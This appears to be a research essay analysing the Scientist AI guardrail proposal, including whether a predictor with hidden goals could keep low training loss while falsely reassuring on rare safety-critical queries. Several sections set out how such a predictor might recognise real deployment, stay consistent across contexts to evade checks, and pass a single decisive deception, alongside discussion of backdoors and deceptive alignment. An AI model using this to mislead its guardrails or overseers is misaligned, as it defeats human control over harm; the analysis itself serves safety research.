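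They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 random token sequences were approximately normal, and so were the larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. It was unclear whether the larger model's rewards for random sequences were heavy-tailed. A search for high-reward sequences found none that would let a model raise its average reward much with little divergence. A model that wrote the best one 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13 nats and raise its average reward by about 0.02. This is decent evidence that the tails are light in those two models, though nobody can search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

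The theorem also applies to a predictor, with the target replacing the trained model and the predictor replacing the base. A predictor whose damage forecasts are heavy-tailed can therefore underestimate the average damage by any amount with negligible excess loss. A predictor can also overestimate the average with little excess loss, even without heavy tails.

Bounding the reward prevents the problem, but a trading system with capped rewards, to use Kwa and colleagues' example, has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. The Scientist AI guardrail has such a cap built in, because the harmful event H either happens or doesn't. To account for how bad a harm is, designers would have to define separate events for different severities.

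### Margins and abstention

Bengio and colleagues propose a conservative margin, which is the obvious protection against flipped decisions. If the predicted risk is off by at most 0.2 percentage points, a guardrail that must keep risk below 1 percent can release answers with a predicted risk below 0.8 percent.

In the cost model, this margin makes the worst mistake more expensive. Without it, the guardrail might release an answer with a true risk of 1.2 percent, which loses $2,000. With it, the guardrail might block an answer with a true risk of 0.6 percent, which costs $10,000 and avoids an expected harm of $6,000, for a loss of $4,000. A margin makes sense if the limit on risk is strict, or if designers suspect that the harm is worse than their threshold implies. It doesn't lower the expected cost when the threshold already reflects the stakes.

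A margin in log-odds needs much greater accuracy. The guardrail compares two predicted risks, one for releasing the answer and one for staying silent. If both are small and each can be wrong by a factor of two, the estimated rise in log-odds can be wrong by about 1.39. A guardrail that has to rule out a doubling of the odds, a rise of 0.69, would then have to withhold every answer. Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out, but developers can't assume that the errors will be equal. Keeping the possible error to half of 0.69 would require each probability to be within about 19 percent of its target. For risks near one in a million, developers could guarantee this only with an excess loss below about 0.000000015 nats on those queries.

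Bengio and colleagues assume a setting in which withholding an answer is the conservative option and nothing happens by default. But if a doctor asks about a dose in an emergency, silence may be more dangerous than a doubtful answer. They say such settings need a separate analysis of the threshold.

### The most cautious plausible theory

A margin guards against an error of known size in one probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different danger, that the true theory has only a minority of the posterior probability and averaging over theories hides the harm it predicts. The paper proposes using the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction k of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories.

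Suppose there are three theories.

| Posterior probability of the theory | Risk of harm according to it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 9% | 5% |
| 1% | 60% |

The average risk is 1.1 percent. Lowering k from 0.05 to 0.005 brings the least probable theory into the cautious estimate, which raises that estimate from 5 percent to 60 percent.

If k is small enough, the cautious estimate is very likely to be at least as high as the true risk at all times, even if the kind of data changes. To limit the chance of failure to 1 percent, k must be below a hundredth of the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is one in a million, k must be below 10^(−8), and a threshold that low can admit a great many strange theories.

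The 2024 paper tests this on a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 rounds and dies if a reward exceeds a set level. The guardrail rejected almost all actions when k was very small, so the agent rarely died but earned little, while with k near 1 it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. At intermediate values of k, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, so the more cautious method had no clear advantage in this game. Many agents died even with a guardrail that used the true theory when it allowed a 10 percent risk per round, because 25 rounds at that risk give a 93 percent chance of death.

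The rule also has a threshold, and at k = 0.01 the least probable theory in the table only just meets it. If a predictor gave that theory a slightly lower probability, the estimated risk would fall from 60 to 5 percent. The paper lists the effect of such approximation errors as an open problem, along with excessive caution.

### Forecasts that are safe to act on

Calibration also protects decisions. Suppose a predictor reports a 0.9 percent chance of harm for a group of queries, but harm follows 1.1 percent of them. A guardrail with a 1 percent threshold would do better to block those queries. The possible gain from such a change of response is called swap regret. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains that forecasts are calibrated exactly when no decision-maker who trusts them has any swap regret. The Calibration Decision Loss is the largest swap regret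 over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, so it measures how badly a predictor can mislead its users in this sense.

This measure takes a lot of data to estimate, and it can change sharply when forecasts barely change, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out. Suppose a predictor reports 49.9 percent before every no and 50.1 percent before every yes. A user who reviews every case above 40 percent wastes a review on half the cases and would gain a lot by skipping those reported at 49.9 percent. If the predictor reported 50 percent every time, each forecast would move by only 0.1 percentage points, but the predictor would be perfectly calibrated and the regret would be zero.

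Adding a little noise to the forecasts smooths out such jumps. For example, a guardrail could block answers with a probability that rises linearly from zero at a predicted risk of 0.5 percent to one at 1.5 percent. Reporting 0.9 percent instead of 1.1 would then lower the chance of blocking from 60 to 40 percent, rather than from 100 percent to zero. But even with perfect forecasts, the guardrail would release 40 percent of the answers with a 1.1 percent risk. The guarantees for noisy decisions are also weaker, because they limit regret only to the order of the square root of a smoothed calibration error.

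Full calibration becomes impractical when there are many possible outcomes. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) study how a cautious user should act on forecasts with weaker guarantees. Their rule maximizes expected value in the worst case that the guarantee allows. They prove that if the forecasts are decision-calibrated, meaning right on average over the cases that lead to each action, following the rule is the same as taking the forecast at face value. If they are not, the user acts on a more pessimistic probability. In tests on two datasets, the rule did better than taking the forecasts at face value when the data shifted in ways the guarantee still allowed, and only slightly worse when there was no shift.

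For a guardrail, decision calibration requires only that the average predicted risk be correct among released answers and among blocked ones. Developers could check this for released answers if they eventually learned which ones caused harm, but they would have no such record for blocked answers. Even when both averages are correct, an individual answer can be much more dangerous than predicted. If the predictor reports a risk of 0.5 percent for each of 1,000 released answers and one has a true risk of 40 percent, a rule based only on the forecasts cannot identify it.

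## Could a predictor with goals keep near-optimal loss and deviate only where it matters?

The errors discussed so far could have any cause, such as too little data or too small a network. Some AI safety researchers worry in particular about a predictor that has its own goals and misreports probabilities when this serves those goals. Such a predictor does exist among all possible predictors. Two separate questions are whether it could carry out the deviation in practice and whether training would ever produce it.

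### Constructing a selective deviation

Pick any set S of queries. Let the predictor Q copy the target posterior on every query outside S and answer differently inside it. Its excess loss is then

ε = π(S)·D,

where π(S) is the share of training queries that fall in S and D is the average KL divergence on them. Suppose S contains one query in a million, each about an action with a 20 percent chance of harm, and Q answers 0.1 percent. D is kl(0.2‖0.001) = 0.88 nats, so ε is 0.00000088 nats. If no query from S ever comes up in training, ε is zero.

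Nobody can compute the posterior, so a realistic version would start from a trained network, but the arithmetic hardly changes. If the network has an average excess loss of 0.001 nats and answers the queries in S correctly, changing those answers to 0.1 percent increases that excess loss by less than a thousandth of its original value.

This construction doesn't involve a goal, but a goal would determine both S and the answers. Exceptions scattered at random would mostly fall on questions about rainfall or chess, and many would overstate a risk. A predictor with a goal would give false answers only where they advance that goal. We can't tell from a few wrong answers which kind of predictor gave them, but we might be able to tell by changing the circumstances. If the designers lowered the guardrail's threshold from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, a predictor that answered 0.1 percent to get something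 released would have to lower its answer, while one that was simply ignorant about the subject would still answer 0.1 percent.

### What carrying it out would take

The predictor would have to recognize the queries in S. Part of this is easy in the Scientist AI design, because the guardrail's queries have a fixed form that any competent network can distinguish from unrelated questions. Telling a real deployment query from a training or test query of the same form is harder.

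Suppose the predictor spots half of the real cases and mistakes one in 10,000 other queries for a real one. If each false alarm in training adds 0.88 nats, the average loss rises by 0.000088 nats. That is a hundred times the excess in the construction above, but far below the 0.002 nats by which training runs can differ by chance. But if only one query in a million is a real case, false alarms outnumber successful deviations by 200 to 1, and a tester could notice any of these false alarms.

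Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to make recognition harder by having the system answer each query with no memory of earlier ones. They note that a hidden agent could still try to infer its situation from the wording of a question, so they suggest leaving the AI out of the question or stipulating that it is disconnected from the world. A guardrail can't fully follow this advice, because its question is about the effects of releasing the AI's own answer. In the 2026 version of the design, the context of that question may also include past queries, which would restore some of the memory.

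The queries in S must also be rare or absent in training, because their average excess loss is at most ε/π(S). A predictor whose goal required false answers to common questions could not keep a low loss.

False answers also have to fit with the answers to related questions. Suppose the Predictor gives a 50 percent chance that certain steps produce a toxin, and a 40 percent chance that, if they do, somebody would use it to do harm. Together these imply a risk of at least 20 percent, so an answer of 0.1 percent for the risk itself contradicts them. The Scientist AI design uses such relations through a component called the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements like these two. The Predictor gives each one a probability, and the system uses these probabilities to work out its final answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that a false reassurance of this kind adds to the loss if every step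 is plausible but the conclusion is wrong.

There seems to be a way around this obstacle. The predictor sees the context of every question, so in contexts that belong to S it could answer as the posterior would if one false premise were true, for example that the recipe contains a fatal mistake. Its answers in that context would then agree with one another, because they would come from one coherent distribution. To detect the falsehood, someone would have to compare them with answers from other contexts, perhaps by asking about the same recipe as a plain chemistry question. To stay consistent across contexts, the predictor would have to extend the falsehood to more questions, which would enlarge S and raise the excess loss. Bengio and colleagues concede that a process inside the network could produce coherent explanations in general while steering the answers that matter for safety.

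Finally, the changed answers need enough influence. A Predictor only answers what others ask, so harm requires somebody else, perhaps an untrusted AI agent, to propose something dangerous. For a toxin, one wrong release might be enough. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harms that need many false reassurances or very large ones, and they call this pattern "high-loss, coordinated behavior". The behavior would have to be coordinated, but its average loss could be tiny. Ten thousand false reassurances at 0.88 nats each, spread over 10^12 training queries, add less than 0.00000001 nats to the average loss.

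### Strategic theories inside a prior

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave one reason for concern in a 2016 blog post. His argument is about an idealized predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior. This predictor considers every computer program that could have produced its data and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes how this could happen. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of them. These beings might realize that somebody in another universe uses programs like the one they live in to make predictions. If they arranged for their universe to output the right data, their program would keep a high weight. Then, when an important decision depended on the next prediction, they could output whatever served their interests.

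Xu estimates that it takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify a universe with such beings in it. Any program that predicts our data must also single out our situation, which he estimates takes a million bytes or more. The beings could do this with fewer bits than an honest program by ignoring most of the worlds they might influence. If they care about one world in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand, they gain a factor of 10^9 to 10^12 in the worlds they target, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length.

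Michael Cohen, a co-author of both main Scientist AI papers, disagrees. He and Christiano argued about it in the comments on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). Cohen objected that the beings cannot find out which features of their universe the program outputs, however intelligent they are. In his example, each of 80 instructions might write a 0, a 1 or nothing, which leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Christiano replied that the honest program has a similar problem, since it has to pick out the recordings of one camera on Earth from everything else in the universe. He also argued that the beings could write their message in many conspicuous places at once.

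Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rebut this argument along with five others. They point out that the beings must draw the data they send from some distribution over worlds worth influencing. A program could draw from that distribution directly, without the beings, and would seemingly be shorter. This seems the stronger side of the argument, but it still depends on comparing the lengths of programs that nobody can write down. By contrast, Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) gives the argument some credence, partly because the Solomonoff prior ignores that something in our universe has to compute the prediction. Wyeth still has many reservations.

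No network could simulate a universe, and Mark Xu notes that penalizing slow programs might weaken the argument. But a network could still contain a much smaller strategic reasoner, and Xu says Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks.

If Christiano is right, the deviation has no excess loss. The strategic theory is part of the posterior, so a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would pass on the theory's false answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being such an agent. If such a theory came to dominate, they argue, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. They add that the theory would also predict the harms the agent causes, which would make the guardrail more cautious. That last point holds for an agent inside our world but not for Christiano's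 beings, because their theory predicts whatever they choose to output, and they could choose "no harm" just before a harm occurs.

### Do accurate predictors become planners?

Cohen and Hutter trace another argument, which they call the Attention Director Argument, to a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. To predict something difficult, a system has to choose what to compute next, and choosing well means working towards a goal, in this case accuracy. A capable enough system might discover that it could also improve its accuracy by acting on the world, for instance by getting more computers or making events easier to predict.

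Training on a fixed dataset never rewards a predictor for deviating, because its predictions can't change data already collected. If a system gave up some accuracy now for an advantage later, its loss would rise, and gradient descent would weaken whatever caused the error. But a system that knew it was in training could predict honestly until training ended. In their 2019 argument about deceptive alignment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed that a system with a long-term goal would perform well in training so that training did not change the goal.

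Such a system would fit the training data, but so would a predictor that is accurate throughout training and afterwards answers 50 percent to everything, and nobody expects training to produce that. Anyone who expects training to produce the planner has to explain why it would find the planner in particular.

The planner would also have to survive correction of its early mistakes. Before it could reliably recognize training, it would sometimes deviate during training. If it deviated on one in every 10,000 queries, gradient descent would correct it 100,000 times over a billion training queries. Each correction could improve its recognition of training or weaken its planning, and weakening the planning seems the simpler change.

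Cohen and Hutter give two further reasons for doubt. First, a predictor trained on records of human behavior has never observed any effect of its own outputs, so a model of the world in which its outputs have effects would add complexity without improving its predictions. Second, the only useful thing the planning part of the network could do during training is constantly signal the rest of the network to predict honestly. A fixed value could do the same, so training would tend to replace the planning part with one and use the capacity for something else.

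The point about constants is persuasive if the planning part does nothing else. If the same machinery also determines what to compute next, as in the Attention Director Argument, training would tend to keep it. The point about unobserved effects is weaker for a model trained on the internet, which includes many documents about how developers train and deploy predictors. A model could learn from them that systems like it affect the world, though much more would be needed for it to act on that knowledge.

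Two of the other arguments Cohen and Hutter rebut also concern how a goal could enter a predictor. One, from Yudkowsky in 2023, is that a system able to predict people who plan must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning subroutine only produces a plan, which someone or something still has to carry out, and that a predictor has no use for a subroutine that plans its own effects on the computer it runs on.

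The other, from David Krueger in 2019, is that "achieve X" can be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve X as a human would". A predictor might then expect ruthless optimization in contexts where the few people it had observed happened to act optimally. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to model all its data, and that a theory that predicts human behavior in most contexts and perfect optimization in a few is cumbersome. They are probably right, but a network with limited capacity may still learn such a theory, because errors in rare contexts barely raise its average loss.

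Their main argument has the same gap. They argue that a system that took over the world and killed everyone would be a very poor imitation of a human, because no human has ever done this. That's true, but a low average loss doesn't guarantee good imitation on every occasion.

### The double penalty for a hidden agenda

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that the posterior would penalize a theory with a hidden agenda in two ways. The agenda makes the theory longer, and ten extra bits cut its prior probability by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. It also makes the predictions worse, because the network that approximates the posterior has limited computing power, and whatever it uses to plan a world takeover is unavailable for prediction. They add that this threat needs more research.

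If a deviation never occurs in training, the false answers themselves don't worsen the fit, so the only penalty is whatever accuracy the predictor loses elsewhere because of the planning. An elaborate plan might reduce accuracy a lot, but recognizing a few situations and answering with a low number would reduce it very little.

The penalty for length still applies, and it has a strong effect in an exact Bayesian average. Suppose an honest theory gives a risk of 20 percent, and a copy of it with a ten-bit exception gives zero. If both explain the data equally well, the average is 19.98 percent, even if training never included the query.

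This protection comes from the averaging, and a trained network may not average. If it has in effect settled on the copy with the exception, its answer is zero. The factor of 1,024 would make settling on that copy unlikely if gradient descent arrived at theories in proportion to their posterior probability, but that is an assumption about gradient descent and does not follow from the penalty.

People also disagree about how many bits an agenda takes. Mark Xu considers the objection that a program which predicts well and then turns malign must be longer than one that never turns. He answers that a reasoner with a goal can work out for itself that it should predict well until the important moment, so the program doesn't have to specify the switch. The program then needs only enough bits for the reasoner and its goal, and the reasoning may improve the predictions enough to make up for those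 bits.

If a strategic theory were 20 bits shorter than the best honest one, it would start out about a million times more likely, and the averaged answer would be practically zero instead of 19.98 percent. The double penalty is therefore a good argument against a theory that adds an agenda to an explanation that was already complete, but a poor one against a theory in which the agenda motivates the predicting.

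### A limited total error

Bayesian prediction has another property that seems to help. Let M be the average of several theories' predictions, weighted by their prior probabilities, and let w be the weight of the true theory P. M gives any sequence of outcomes at least w times the probability that P gives it, so ln(P/M) is never more than ln(1/w). By the chain rule, the expected excess losses on successive queries then satisfy

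Σ E[excess loss on query t] ≤ ln(1/w),

however many queries there are. If w is one in a million, the total is at most 13.8 nats. Answering 0.1 percent when the truth is 20 percent has an excess of 0.88 nats, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 16, even over an unlimited future. For a network with a constant average excess, the total would keep growing.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study a Bayesian imitator that starts out knowing nothing and learns from a demonstrator, such as a human operator, in an environment that never resets. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit.

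A limit on total error does not by itself restrict when the errors happen. Suppose a strategic theory starts with 1,000 times the weight of the true theory, and the two agree on every training query. After a trillion queries, the odds still favor the strategic theory 1,000 to 1. Then the predictor receives a series of queries on which the true theory assigns a 20 percent risk of harm and the strategic theory assigns 0.1 percent.

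| What has happened | Odds, strategic to true | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 1,000 to 1 | 0.12% |
| No harm after the first query | 1,249 to 1 | 0.12% |
| Harm after the first query | 5 to 1 | 3.4% |
| Harm after the first two queries | 1 to 40 | 19.5% |

The harm has to happen twice before the average comes close to the truth. After the first query, there is an 80 percent chance that no harm follows, in which case the strategic theory gains weight. If nobody finds out whether harm followed, the odds don't change. So the limit rules out frequent deception where people observe the outcomes, but it permits a single deception on the question that matters most.

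As a further safeguard, the imitator in the 2022 paper deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator. For example, it could give each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory gives it. If one theory gives a 99 percent probability that the demonstrator would release an answer and another gives 1 percent, then releasing and withholding each get 1 percent, and the imitator asks 98 percent of the time. Cohen and colleagues show that these requests quickly become rare as the imitator learns.

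The predictor requests a demonstration whenever plausible theories give different answers, so this method works even for a deviation that never occurred in training. The true theory must be among the plausible ones, and the demonstrator must know the answer, as an operator does when the question is whether they would release a document. Nobody can demonstrate the posterior probability that a new compound will kill someone. An ordinary network trained on log loss also has no explicit list of theories whose answers it could compare.

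Keeping an agent close to a Bayesian imitator is not enough either. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) studied agents that maximize reward under a penalty for KL divergence from a trusted policy. They showed that the penalty is unreliable when the divergence is measured from a Bayesian imitator of that policy instead. In an unprecedented situation, the imitator assigns some probability to a trusted person doing something unusual, so the agent can do the same with only a modest divergence.

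### Evidence from trained models

Researchers can train language models to behave differently under one narrow condition while their ordinary performance stays the same, so a network can represent and carry out a selective deviation. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that in small models, poisoned data that has little effect alone can, when combined with clean, contrasting data, create a hidden backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only under a particular condition. This may be because the clean examples penalize the behavior everywhere else, so the model learns to confine it to that condition.

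There is also evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Bengio said in the 80,000 Hours interview that current systems are likely to know when people are testing them. The 2026 Scientist AI paper cites several studies in which models behaved differently when they detected an evaluation. A predictor that deviated only in real use would need to detect tests more reliably than this, because mistaking a single test for real use could expose it.

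The evidence on consistency gives little support to either side. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, a model that failed one easy question often passed others that required the same skill, so models evidently give inconsistent answers without any agenda. Consistency checks would therefore raise many false alarms, and testers could easily mistake a strategic inconsistency for an ordinary error.

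None of these results shows that a predictor trained only to predict would acquire a goal. In the experiments on conditional behavior, the researchers put the behavior into the training data. Developers trained GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out tasks, and that training may partly explain its ability to recognize tests. A pure predictor could learn to recognize tests from descriptions in the text it reads, but it would still need a reason to answer differently. The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because ordinary tests would probably miss a selective deviation.

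The evidence matters more if developers take the shortcut of fine-tuning an existing language model into a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify that a Scientist AI Predictor should not start from such a model, but they suggest fine-tuning one as an experiment. The resulting Predictor could inherit conditional behavior from the original model. If the fine-tuning data never included the condition that triggers this behavior, the behavior would add nothing to the loss, so training would not directly remove it.

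## Are dangerous low-loss predictors too rare for training to find?

Some predictors with a given small loss would give false reassurances on exactly the queries that matter. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to end at one of these, because they are rare at every level of loss and nothing in the training process favors them. In his keynote talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued informally that predictors with agency fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) Theorem 5.26 of the 2026 paper is the formal version and, unlike the limit result, applies at every step of training.

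### Loss bands and the theorem

Training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different predictors, and the theorem limits the probability that a run produces a dangerous one. A predictor Q is dangerous if a_H(Q) is above A_safe, that is, if running it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm H by more than the designers accept. The definition depends only on this increase, so a predictor can be dangerous because it is scheming or merely because it is ignorant.

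Now sort all predictors into loss bands, for example those with a loss between 0.10 and 0.11 nats, those between 0.11 and 0.12, and so on. Write Pr₀ for probabilities over untrained networks and Pr_t for probabilities after t steps of training. Two numbers enter the theorem:

- R_shell is the largest value of Pr₀(dangerous | B) over all bands B.
- C_bad is a number such that Pr_t(dangerous | B) ≤ C_bad·Pr₀(dangerous | B) for every band and every step.

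So R_shell measures how common dangerous predictors are before training, among predictors with similar loss, and C_bad measures how much training can multiply that share. The theorem is

Pr_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For the proof, split the probability by band and apply the two definitions in turn:

Pr_t(dangerous) = Σ Pr_t(dangerous | B)·Pr_t(B)
≤ Σ C_bad·Pr₀(dangerous | B)·Pr_t(B)
≤ C_bad·R_shell·Σ Pr_t(B) = C_bad·R_shell.

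The last step holds because every predictor is in some band, so the probabilities Pr_t(B) add up to 1. Here is a case with two bands and a C_bad of 50.

| Loss band (nats) | Share of runs that end there | Dangerous share before training | Largest dangerous share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.11 | 70% | 1 in a million | 50 in a million |
| 0.11 to 0.12 | 30% | 4 in a million | 200 in a million |

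At most 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 200 = 95 runs in a million end at a dangerous predictor. The theorem's limit is 50 × 4 = 200 in a million.

Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is algebraic once one grants a finite C_bad. The proof uses no facts about harm, honesty or goals, so it would work equally well for another property, such as being bad at chess. The inequality also holds when training is disastrous. If R_shell is 10⁻²⁰ and one run in ten still produces a dangerous predictor, then C_bad is at least 10¹⁹ and the inequality is true. The substantive claim is that the product of C_bad and R_shell is small.

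### Why they expect dangerous predictors to be rare

The argument for a small R_shell concerns harms that a predictor could hardly cause by accident. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a Scientist AI guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe psychological harm to many users who were healthy at the start. They suppose that this takes 100 safety-critical turns with each of 100 users, so the guardrail has to pass 10,000 replies that it should have blocked. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

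0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000).

They call the 1 percent illustrative and warn that the theorem does not assume the errors are independent. R_shell is the actual share of predictors with the whole pattern, however the errors depend on one another. Their other examples are an AI system escaping human oversight and one actor accumulating excessive resources. They expect both to require many false reassurances that are consistent with one another.

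### What training never rewards

Consequence-invariance is supposed to make C_bad small. LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, names this property as one of the design's two key ingredients, along with the separation of facts from claims about them. Stated informally, consequence-invariance forbids any training signal that rewards, penalizes or selects a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers.

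Suppose developers have two saved versions of a network that fit the data equally well. One forecasts bank runs, and its published forecasts help cause them. Choosing between the versions by their accuracy after release would favor the one that makes its own forecasts come true. Under the rule, developers can compare the two only on the fixed dataset. They may still train the Predictor to answer questions about the effects of its answers, and record what happened after release as ordinary data for a later training run. But the rule also bars them from letting deployment outcomes influence their choice of future Predictors. Taken literally, this demanding requirement would stop developers from abandoning a design because it had done badly in use.

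The formal version is a symmetry argument. Some ways of swapping possible futures leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails in all future coin tosses. For any such swap, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast whenever the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent, so publishing any forecast in this range makes it correct. A predictor could use this freedom to steer the marker to position 10 by forecasting 75 percent whenever the marker is left of 10 and 25 percent whenever it is right of 10.

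Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged in this example, so an invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If it forecasts 75 percent at position 5, it must forecast 25 percent at −5. No invariant predictor can steer to position 10, because that requires forecasting 75 percent at both positions. But the symmetry allows steering to position 0, which requires 25 percent at 5 and 75 percent at −5. The paper points out this gap and adds that the protection symmetry gives depends on how many such symmetries exist for a given harm.

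The requirement also applies to the training process, not to each predictor, because a network with random starting weights will never be exactly symmetric. A symmetric process could still produce predictors that steer to 10 in half of the runs and to −10 in the other half. If training and the starting distribution treat N mutually exclusive outcomes alike, and no predictor steers towards more than one, then at most 1/N of the runs can produce a predictor that steers towards any given outcome. That is a strong result if N is a million, but it is hard to think of even one mirror image of "humans lose control of their AI systems" that is equally probable under a reasonable prior.

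So the formal symmetry probably matters less to the argument than the informal rule, which removes the most obvious reason training would favor harmful predictors. Any remaining enrichment of harmful predictors would have to come from accidental correlations between danger and properties that affect training, such as accuracy or gradient size.

### The geometry of a loss band

Appendix B of the 2026 paper tries to estimate how rare dangerous low-loss predictors are. Near the target posterior, excess log loss is approximately a weighted sum of squared errors, one for each query. If we scale the errors to absorb the weights, predictors with equal loss lie on a sphere around the posterior in d dimensions, where d is the number of queries. Harm depends on only m of these d directions.

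Lemma B.5 is about the share of a predictor's loss that falls on the harmful directions when the predictor is drawn uniformly from such a sphere. This share averages m/d, which is 1 percent with 10 harmful directions among 1,000. Suppose a predictor is dangerous only if the share reaches v = 10 percent, ten times the average.

To find the probability, draw d independent standard normal numbers and rescale them to the sphere. Let X be the sum of squares in the m harmful directions and Y the sum in the rest. The share is at least v when (1 − v)X − vY is not negative. For suitable s > 0, the probability of that is at most the average of exp(s(1 − v)X − svY), which equals

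(1 − 2s(1 − v))^(−m/2) · (1 + 2sv)^(−(d − m)/2).

Choosing s so that the first bracket is (m/d)/v makes the second (1 − m/d)/(1 − v), and the limit becomes

exp(−(d/2)·kl(m/d‖v)).

Here kl(0.01‖0.1) is 0.0713, and multiplying by 500 gives 35.7, so the probability is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Bengio and colleagues print the lemma with the two arguments of kl reversed. Then kl(0.1‖0.01) is 0.1445, the exponent is 72.2 and the upper limit is about 4 × 10⁻³². That limit must be wrong, because the exact probability is 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, the chance of at most four heads in 499 tosses of a coin that lands heads 10 percent of the time. The error doesn't affect Theorem 5.26, and the corrected number is still tiny.

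More depends on how much concentration a dangerous predictor needs.

| Share of the loss on the 10 harmful directions | Exact probability of at least this share |
|---|---|
| 1% (the average) | 44% |
| 2% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 0.00002% |
| 10% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

If the 1,000 queries have equal weight and the average excess loss is 0.001 nats, a tenfold concentration on the harmful queries gives each of them an excess loss of 0.01 nats. With that much excess loss, a predictor can report a 1 percent risk as 0.16 percent. Nobody has derived the required concentration for a real harm. The lemma is also conservative in one respect, because it treats overstated risks as dangerous along with understated ones.

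The sphere is a special case. The general bound for a band has four terms:

Pr_t(dangerous | B) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ).

The last term, dΨ, is the rarity exponent, 35.7 in the example. N is the number of error patterns that would each be enough to cause the harm. K₀ allows for untrained networks being spread unevenly over the band, and K is the logarithm of the largest factor by which training-visible features can raise the dangerous share. Working band by band also avoids a weakness of the main theorem, which can multiply the worst R_shell from one band by the worst enrichment from another.

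Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to grow only in proportion to m, while the rarity exponent grows with the much larger d, but the constants matter. If K were 3 nats for each of the 10 harmful directions, the limit in the example would rise from 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 0.003, and at 4 nats it would exceed 1. The number of patterns, N, matters as much. If any 10 errors among 20 relevant queries would suffice, N is 184,756 and the limit is 6 × 10⁻¹¹. If any 10 among all 1,000 would suffice, ln N is 54 and the bound is useless.

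Dangerous predictors also do not necessarily become rarer as d grows. When m/d is small, the limit for a k-fold concentration is about exp(−(m/2)(k − 1 − ln k)), which does not depend on d. With 10 harmful directions among a million, the limit for a tenfold concentration is still about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Rarity grows with d only if harm requires a fixed fraction of the total loss, however many other queries there are. If 10 directions out of a million had to hold 10 percent of the loss, the limit would be below 10^(−22,000). But the number of false reassurances that makes a predictor harmful does not grow with the number of other subjects people can ask it about.

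### Errors that move together

A neural network computes thousands of its answers from the same internal features, so changing one feature changes all of those answers.

In the chatbot example, suppose one network in a million has a feature that makes each of the 10,000 errors 99.99 percent likely, and in all other networks the errors are independent with a probability of 1 percent each. The chance of any single error is still about 1 percent. But the chance of all 10,000 is now one in a million times 0.9999^10,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷, whereas it would be 10^(−20,000) if the errors were independent in every network. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the rate of the whole pattern from the rate of single errors.

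Such a feature can be ordinary. If the Predictor treated "severe harm" as meaning only bodily injury, it would underrate every psychological harm without any plan to do so. Training could even encourage a similar error. Relying on official statements that a product is safe would lower the loss on many common questions, because such statements are usually true, but it might also lower the estimated risk on thousands of rare questions where they are false. C_bad has to cover accidental correlations like these.

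Bengio and colleagues' definition of m addresses this by counting only independent deviations, so 10 harmful answers controlled by one feature count as one. That is the right way to count, but it makes dangerous predictors far less rare. Suppose the 1,000 answers depend on only 100 features, each controlling 10 answers, and one feature controls the 10 harmful ones. The sphere then has 100 dimensions and one harmful direction, and the probability of a tenfold concentration rises from 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ to about one in 800.

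They also argue that where the data leave a word's meaning unclear, the posterior should spread its probability across the possible readings, and a dangerous reading among them would make the guardrail more cautious. They add that a misreading that systematically favored H would count as dangerous and "must then be rare within the relevant loss bands". The first point is a good reason to want the Predictor close to the posterior, but the second assumes that dangerous misreadings are rare, which the argument is supposed to establish.

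### Errors the loss hardly sees

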